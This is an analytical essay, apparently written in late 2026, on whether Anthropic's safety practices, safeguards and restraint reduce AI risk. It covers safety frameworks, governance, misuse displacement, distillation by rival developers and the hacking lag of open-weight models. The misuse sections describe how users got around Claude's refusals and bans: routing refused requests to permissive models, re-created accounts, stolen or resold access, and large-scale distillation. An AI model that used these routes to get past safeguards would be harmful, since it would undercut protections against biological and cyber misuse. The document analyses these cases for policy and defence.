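On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave it 174 points, against 169 for the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point jump is about four months of progress. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertised "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". The company made the model available to everyone, at a lower price than the one before. It still held some abilities back, as it had with the limited release of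 Claude Mythos Preview that spring. Only approved organisations could use the version without the strongest safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. But those limits are meant to prevent misuse and do little to hide from rivals how good the model is.

OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 within about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models together at the top of the index. Training a frontier model takes longer than a week, so OpenAI must have been building Astra long before it saw Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 sped up OpenAI at all, the effect will show in OpenAI's next models.

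Anthropic's largest effect on the pace of AI may come from coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Anthropic developed its agents itself, whereas its founders worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3 while at OpenAI. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI launched a similar product three months later. Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April and Google in June. Rivals could not have started from nothing in so short a time, but Anthropic's success with programmers gave them a good reason to invest more in coding agents.

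Anthropic has kept an advantage in software engineering even when behind overall. When GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 still scored higher on software engineering, 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). That matters more than a lead in most other subjects, because building AI is largely writing software. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024. This doesn't imply eight times the progress, since much of the code may be routine and people still choose what to work on. But if even a small part of that gain carries over to research, Anthropic is now speeding up AI in a way that it wasn't when it held back the first Claude.

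## Whether safety practices spread to other developers and last

Even if Anthropic is speeding up AI, it can lower the total risk by getting its rivals to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped. The rivals would have to copy precautions that matter and keep following them when they become burdensome. Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to check, because developers publish them and outsiders can compare each version with the last. Anthropic (2026) writes in its running record of changes to its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that the original goal was to provide an example from which others might draw inspiration.

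### Five frameworks in two years

| Developer | First framework | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Six weeks before the first international AI safety summit, in Britain |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | About six weeks after that summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Four days before the summit in Seoul |
| Meta | February 2025 | One week before the summit in Paris |
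| xAI | February 2025 as a draft, August 2025 in full | The draft came out around the Paris summit |

At Seoul, 16 companies, including all five in the table, promised governments that they would publish a framework before the Paris summit. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

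Imitation could explain the early part of the sequence. OpenAI followed Anthropic within three months with a document that also listed dangerous abilities, set a scale for each, and specified the protections a model needs at each level. The two companies compete for the same researchers, which gave OpenAI a reason to match Anthropic. But the British government had asked the leading developers to describe their safety policies before its summit, and OpenAI announced in October 2023 that it was working on such a policy. Both companies may have been responding partly to the government's request.

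They also shared advisers. METR was then a project inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on human feedback. METR's staff helped develop the idea of such policies and published their own description a week after Anthropic's framework appeared. The first frameworks probably resemble each other partly because of this small circle of people.

The government deadline explains Meta's and xAI's frameworks much better than pressure from recruits and customers does. Meta did nothing comparable for 17 months after Anthropic set the example, then published a framework a week before the Paris summit. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within days of the summit. If recruits and customers had been pressing these companies to match Anthropic, the frameworks would have appeared at scattered times.

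Mistral, the leading French developer, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed at Seoul, but neither published a full framework by the deadline. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to June. The reviewers found that Z.ai had no published framework and told Mistral to publish a full one.

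Anthropic may deserve some credit for the deadline, since officials can more easily demand something that a company has already done. Without Anthropic, METR would have needed another developer to go first, and OpenAI was the obvious candidate. So Anthropic probably brought the first frameworks forward by some months and influenced their form, while governments got the slower companies to write theirs.

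Public embarrassment can also spread a practice. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. OpenAI released them from these terms, and Anthropic then admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar ones. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now promises not to impose terms that could discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Here Anthropic followed a less careful company, which had acted after a scandal. Meta still enforces an agreement of this kind, according to the Future of Life Institute.

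### What the frameworks require

A company can publish a safety framework that requires very little of it. xAI's August 2025 framework set the condition that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its thresholds to release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

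The reviewers found milder versions of the same fault at other developers. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic mostly describes its thresholds in words, but the reviewers wanted numbers tied to levels of risk. Some of the frameworks also lack independent audits.

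If the better developers were leading the rest to improve, the grades should converge over time. In the institute's first index in 2024, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies received a D+ or lower. By December 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had nearly caught up with Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that all three had a C+ or a C, and that the other five companies were in the D range.

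Progress had stopped by July 2026, when Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4 on the AI Safety Index, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received an F, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI's fall is difficult to reconcile with the theory that competition spreads good practice. It hires from the same pool of engineers as Anthropic and sells to some of the same customers, so it should have been under more pressure than most to adopt such practices.

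OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic in one of the six areas, risk assessment, because it runs a broader set of tests and works with more outside testers. A race to the top should produce cases like this. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's precaution that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how developers manage risk, ranked them in a similar order in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than weak. By this measure, Meta's late framework was slightly better than Google's, which Google had published nine months earlier and since revised.

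These grades are experts' opinions, and the panels and the list of companies changed between editions. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause. A company can improve its grade by disclosing more, without making its models any safer. Still, no developer, including the overall leader, scored above a C- for its plans to prevent the worst outcomes, such as losing control of superhuman AI.

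Weaker safety practices can also spread between developers. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and later suffered serious consequences for doing so.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

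The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to hold back a model that the developer finds too dangerous for its current protections, even if a rival is about to release something similar. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to do this alone.

OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, announcing that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger in the world had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's reason was that its own safeguards can prevent less of the harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

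In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because its own model would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. OpenAI's clause appeared six months later and closely resembles Anthropic's. If Anthropic's example helped to spread safety frameworks, it may have helped to spread this exception as well.

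Other changes to Anthropic's policy were smaller. After the first year, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests, which could have made its models look less capable than they were. The new version doubled the interval between tests to six months, to avoid rushing them. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse the model by bypassing its safeguards than by stealing it. The argument is reasonable, but a company that revises a standard a week before having to meet it can't expect outsiders to trust its next one.

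The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Until then it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate protections. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

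This uses the counterbalance claim as a reason not to stop. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do. Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Critics replied that Anthropic had never presented the original promise as conditional on other companies making the same one. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who argued for the change, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, was also rather negative at first, but stresses that Anthropic did not lower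 any protection it already had in place.

So far, developers have mostly kept the precautions they had already put in place and weakened the promises that could have made them lose the race. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race predicts the same pattern, because a developer with a close rival risks losing if it is very cautious.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current in December, contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

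| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and clearly nobody else will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
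| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. According to the counterbalance claim, this is when a careful developer is most needed. It is also roughly the situation in late 2026, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model in about a week. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it could continue without breaking either promise.

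The question became practical in November. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if it sees or expects AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the effective computing power behind a model normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would now grow about 81-fold. In July, Anthropic had narrowed the definition to exclude AI help that only kept progress from slowing.

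On 9 November, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Announcing this nine days before selling shares to the public doesn't look like an attempt to define a problem away, although some investors may have taken it as good news about the company's prospects.

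At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that any developer should be able to show that its security would hold against attackers backed by the strongest states, and that not even a developer's own chief executive should be able to get around the controls on its models. Anthropic's own plan is more modest and includes ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive records of AI development inside the company, and published risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

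Anthropic calls the goals in its safety plan public goals, not hard commitments, but it has met some of them. One was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic, which set the goal and judged the result itself, reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

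### Who could stop a company from changing its mind

A company can rewrite its own framework, so safety-minded founders have tried to protect their aims by changing who controls the company.

In 2019 OpenAI created a company under its non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not keep the company together without him. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, and he was back within five days.

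OpenAI announced a plan in 2024 that would have ended the non-profit's control, but backed down in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it removed the cap on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board, so on paper it still controls OpenAI.

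Some critics conclude that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Training the best models costs billions of dollars, and a few investors and cloud companies supply most of the money and machines. They will back the developer that promises the best return, so a careful developer has to behave like its rivals or fall behind. Unusual legal structures survive only until they interfere with profit, because researchers and computing power can move to another company. These critics think technical safety work can still last if it also improves the product.

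Anthropic's structure is partly an answer to this. It is also a public benefit corporation, and a majority of its board is elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. When the company went public in November 2026, it gave outside shareholders almost no control. Fortune reported that October that a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything except the board seats the Trust elects. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth in the company and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

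Ordinary shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic less careful, but they can still sell their shares, and Anthropic needs to raise money cheaply to pay for its next models. Anthropic's governance structure protects the founders' judgement more than any particular commitment. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can't veto a change, though it could eventually replace the directors who voted for it. It did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the promise to pause. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to approve the outside experts who review the company's risk reports. This gives it a real check on what Anthropic publishes, but not on how fast the company develops its models.

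### Refusing the Pentagon

The best evidence that Anthropic will risk revenue for a principle comes from its dispute with the American military. In early 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Anthropic kept its demands, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a hostile country might use against the United States. The company stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly much more in sales to other firms that work for the military.

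Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

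Anthropic kept a commitment when it became costly, which meets one of the conditions for the view that a careful developer helps. It is less clear that this made anyone else more careful. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once, and said it contained limits on the same two uses. Anthropic's stand may have led OpenAI to ask for those limits, or the military may simply have moved its business to a company that was easier to deal with. The appeals court treated a company's continuing control over its model as a reason to distrust the supplier. Many safeguards require that control, so the court's reasoning could discourage other developers from imitating Anthropic.

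Anthropic's record on military work is also mixed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike that killed children at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei has said he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

The refusal came in the same week as the new scaling policy. Anthropic defended a limit on how customers could use its models, at great expense, but gave up a limit on how fast it would build them. The company can survive the revenue it loses by limiting use and still lead, but limiting its speed threatens that lead, which Anthropic thinks its influence depends on.

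### A six-week delay

By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group expects the delay to have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, but it could matter more commercially.

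Anthropic's reassignment of staff may matter more than its delay of a model release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These people can't work on capabilities in the meantime, which is a lot for Anthropic to give up just to look responsible.

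Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The argument about profit-maximisers implies that they should have fallen, because investors would punish every sacrifice of speed. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little, or taken the precautions as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. A delay that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers would test investors' tolerance much more severely.

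In the same essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. But he writes that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### The people inside

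Employees are the remaining check on a company, because they know what it actually does and are hard to replace. Amodei's account of the race to the top also depends on staff bringing their expectations with them when they change companies.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in the autumn of 2026 bears on whether safety practices last. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI gave no details of the alleged breach of its rules, saying only that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

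Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs to punish careless handling of them, but a company that wanted to silence critics would give the same explanation. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, they could slow the spread of safety practices between developers. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Safety practices spread through work like this, and fewer will spread if the remaining staff are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

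Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have also broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it has pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared that the company was not a safe developer. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day trading began, and Coxon spoke to them. Anthropic used to count these critics among its closest allies. It now risks losing the reputation that helped it recruit careful people and press other companies to match it.

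Many of those who stay are worried too. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. The report relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, and outsiders can't test the models. Still, the same fear at both companies suggests that Anthropic's greater care has not solved the problem.

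Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the company could still use the model to build a stronger one, and rivals and regulators would know less about it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic's risk reports cover training as well as release, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely instead of afterwards. A rule that applied only to released models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

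## Whether safeguards reduce misuse or move it to other models

Anthropic's limits on Claude's customers reduce total misuse only if some refused users give up or do less harm with another model.

### How much a refusal prevents

Let B be the harm that blocked users would have done with the guarded model. A share s of that harm would have come from people who now switch to another model. With the substitute, they do a fraction q of the harm they would have done with the original. The safeguard prevents all the harm from people who give up, B(1 − s), and part of the harm from people who switch, Bs(1 − q). In total:

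Reduction in misuse = B(1 − s) + Bs(1 − q) = B(1 − sq)

The figures below are invented, with B set at 100.

| What blocked users can switch to | Share who switch (s) | Harm with the substitute (q) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's equally good model with weaker safeguards | 80% | 95% | 24 |
| Only an open-weight model that is six months behind | 80% | 60% | 52 |
| The same open-weight model, but more people give up | 50% | 60% | 70 |
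| An open-weight model that has caught up | 80% | 100% | 20 |

One developer's safeguards do little to reduce misuse while a rival sells an equally good model with weaker safeguards, and the best American models are now closely matched. If all the leading developers guard their models equally well, people who switch models to avoid safeguards have to fall back on an open-weight model. Persuading rivals to copy a safeguard can therefore do more good than adopting it alone.

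The formula compares a guarded model with the same model unguarded, but the counterbalance claim compares it with a world in which the model doesn't exist and so can't be misused. A refusal reduces total misuse below the level in that world only if the person would have started with a less guarded model without the guarded one, and gives up after being refused. Otherwise, refusals can at most stop the careful developer's model from adding to the harm.

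### What blocked users did next

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many blocked users switch to another model. The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the evidence is better for determined people than for someone who tries a forbidden request once.

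In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposal was to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then set the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The virus research continued, and Claude still helped edit some of its results.

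Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm. But the ban barely interrupted them, and the refusals mostly changed which company's model answered.

Anthropic's safeguards did better against a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but filters on the stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that those two gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the formula, this means the researcher switched models, but q was low.

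When a model refuses a request, some people accept a weaker result instead of switching to another model. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user settled for claims from anonymous sources.

In the clearest case of a deliberate switch, researchers at the Chinese developer Z.ai tried to train their own model on Claude Fable's answers to hacking problems, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, they then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Fable's safeguards worked, but one of the models the researchers used instead was also Anthropic's.

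Apart from one attempt at copying, the cases Anthropic reports include no misuse of Fable or the more restricted Mythos. This is consistent with strong safeguards driving people to weaker models. But Anthropic may also have missed the cleverest misusers, and Fable was on sale for only about three months of the period.

Criminals seem to think the best models are worth some effort to get. One Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. The extortionist would have had little reason to try if an open-weight model had been just as useful.

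The developer of a guarded model can see what people ask it to do, a benefit the formula leaves out. Anthropic found the chikungunya platform by following up a blocked request, and then warned other developers and the authorities. Nobody would have seen the same request on an open-weight model running on a private computer. A careful developer that attracts misusers and reports them might reduce total misuse even if most of them later switch to other models. But people who are banned also learn to go where their requests are less visible.

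### Cheap open models and resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a similar pattern from the victims' side. In November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents, which had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers have automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model.

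Open-weight models and resold access defeat different safeguards. A person running an open-weight model is outside any developer's control. Buyers of resold access to Claude still have to get past its refusals and filters, but bans don't work well against them because the reseller can supply another account. Other people steal access from legitimate customers. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access, which made the activity look like the customers' own.

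The NCSC's finding shows that attackers have alternatives to buying access openly from a careful developer, but not how many turned to them after being refused. Some may have chosen an open-weight model because it was cheap.

A substitute model can be much cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28. On easy targets, an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek's model for each attempt with Claude. This raises q, because a weaker substitute can do as much total harm if it is cheap enough to use on many more victims.

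### How long a safeguard on the best model lasts

A safeguard on the best closed model only delays people who switch to open-weight models. The delay now seems to be about half a year for hacking, and perhaps less for AI abilities in general.

Epoch AI's list of studies, *Open-weight models*, gives the average lag of these models as three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking alone that October. CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the US government, compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. AISI returned to the question in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

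| Tester and date | Ability | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months |

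The gap in hacking has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. The real gap may be wider than some of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 tests of various abilities, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on problems like those in the public tests.

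When the best models are improving quickly, a model that is a few months behind can also be much less capable. In July, British and American testers gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a hacking score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

By November, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that this model performed about as well on three simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June that Anthropic makes available only to selected users. Neither model finished AISI's hardest test. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 therefore kept this level of hacking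 ability from the public for about five months.

AISI calls such a gap "preparation time" for defenders. A developer can renew the gap by guarding each new model as strongly as the last. People who rely on open-weight models would then stay about half a year behind, as long as those models keep trailing closed ones by that much. But the gap is that long only if every closed developer with a comparable model guards it too. Otherwise attackers can immediately use the least guarded of the leading models.

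### When a guarded model trains an unguarded one

A careful developer can shorten this delay without meaning to, because others can copy its model by distillation. The copy can gain much of the original's ability but is not covered by the developer's filters and bans.

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of doing this covertly since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It counted over 12 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. Alibaba allegedly used what it collected to train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

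Blocking dangerous topics isn't enough to stop dangerous abilities from spreading through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could help a model gain hacking or biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little about either subject. The company attributes this to general reasoning, which helps with nearly everything. An answer about ordinary programming can therefore pass every filter and still help train a model that someone else will use for an attack.

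Anthropic itself says that its models have been helping less careful developers catch up, which is a problem for the counterbalance claim. Some of these developers then publish their models' weights.

Nobody has measured how many months Chinese developers gained by copying. If copying cut a developer's lag from seven months to five, for example, every safeguard on an American model would be effective for two months less. The narrowing of the gap that AISI measured is consistent with an effect of this size, but Chinese developers have also improved their own methods, and no study separates the two causes.

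Even less of the gain depends on Anthropic's existence. Z.ai copied another American company's model as well as Claude, and OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. If Claude had not existed, these developers would still have had good models to copy, but they would have missed Claude's particular strength in programming, which was one of Alibaba's main targets.

Anthropic's figures also call for some caution, because Anthropic alone holds most of the evidence behind them and it wants the American government to restrict Chinese developers more tightly. A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how useful they were. Still, a company gains little by exaggerating how often others get past its defences.

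### Why biology is a separate case

Hacking happens on computers, where an AI agent can do most of the work itself. Making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so it matters whether AI helps people in a real laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology (2026)* reports the best test so far. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, a set of techniques for making viruses from genetic material. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Everyone worked without human guidance. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in completing the core set of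 tasks.

If that result held for every model and user, biological safeguards would be blocking very little harm and displacement would hardly matter. But a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate benefit. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and 10% of the internet group succeeded. About 27% of the AI group would have to succeed for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. It would probably have missed a doubling from 10% to 20%, which could matter a great deal if a single success might start an epidemic.

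The models have also improved since mid-2025. Anthropic considers its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. The trial is much weaker evidence about the open-weight models people can download today than about those from early 2026, which by Epoch's general measure had roughly caught up with the closed models of spring 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the same tests.

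Trained scientists might misuse AI in biology too. The users in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, who already had the practical skills that the volunteers lacked. Two of them used Claude to redesign or optimise toxins, and its filters largely didn't block them, because Anthropic designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons. The same work can lead to painkillers or poisons, and a filter can't identify the scientist's purpose from the question alone.

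Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Everyone else would have to wait until a less guarded model has the same abilities. The wait could be longer or shorter than it is for hacking, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

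## Whether defenders with better models stay ahead of attackers

If a careful developer withholds its strongest model from the public, it may take some months for an open-weight model to catch up. That delay protects people only if defenders use the time. Computer security is the clearest test of whether they do, because attackers and defenders work on the same software with similar models, and both leave records. The main case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave to selected defenders instead of the public.

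### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into a program through a flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model Mythos Preview could do both, mostly without human guidance. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

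Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten and completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. But nobody was defending these networks, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the tests don't show how it would do against a well-defended company.

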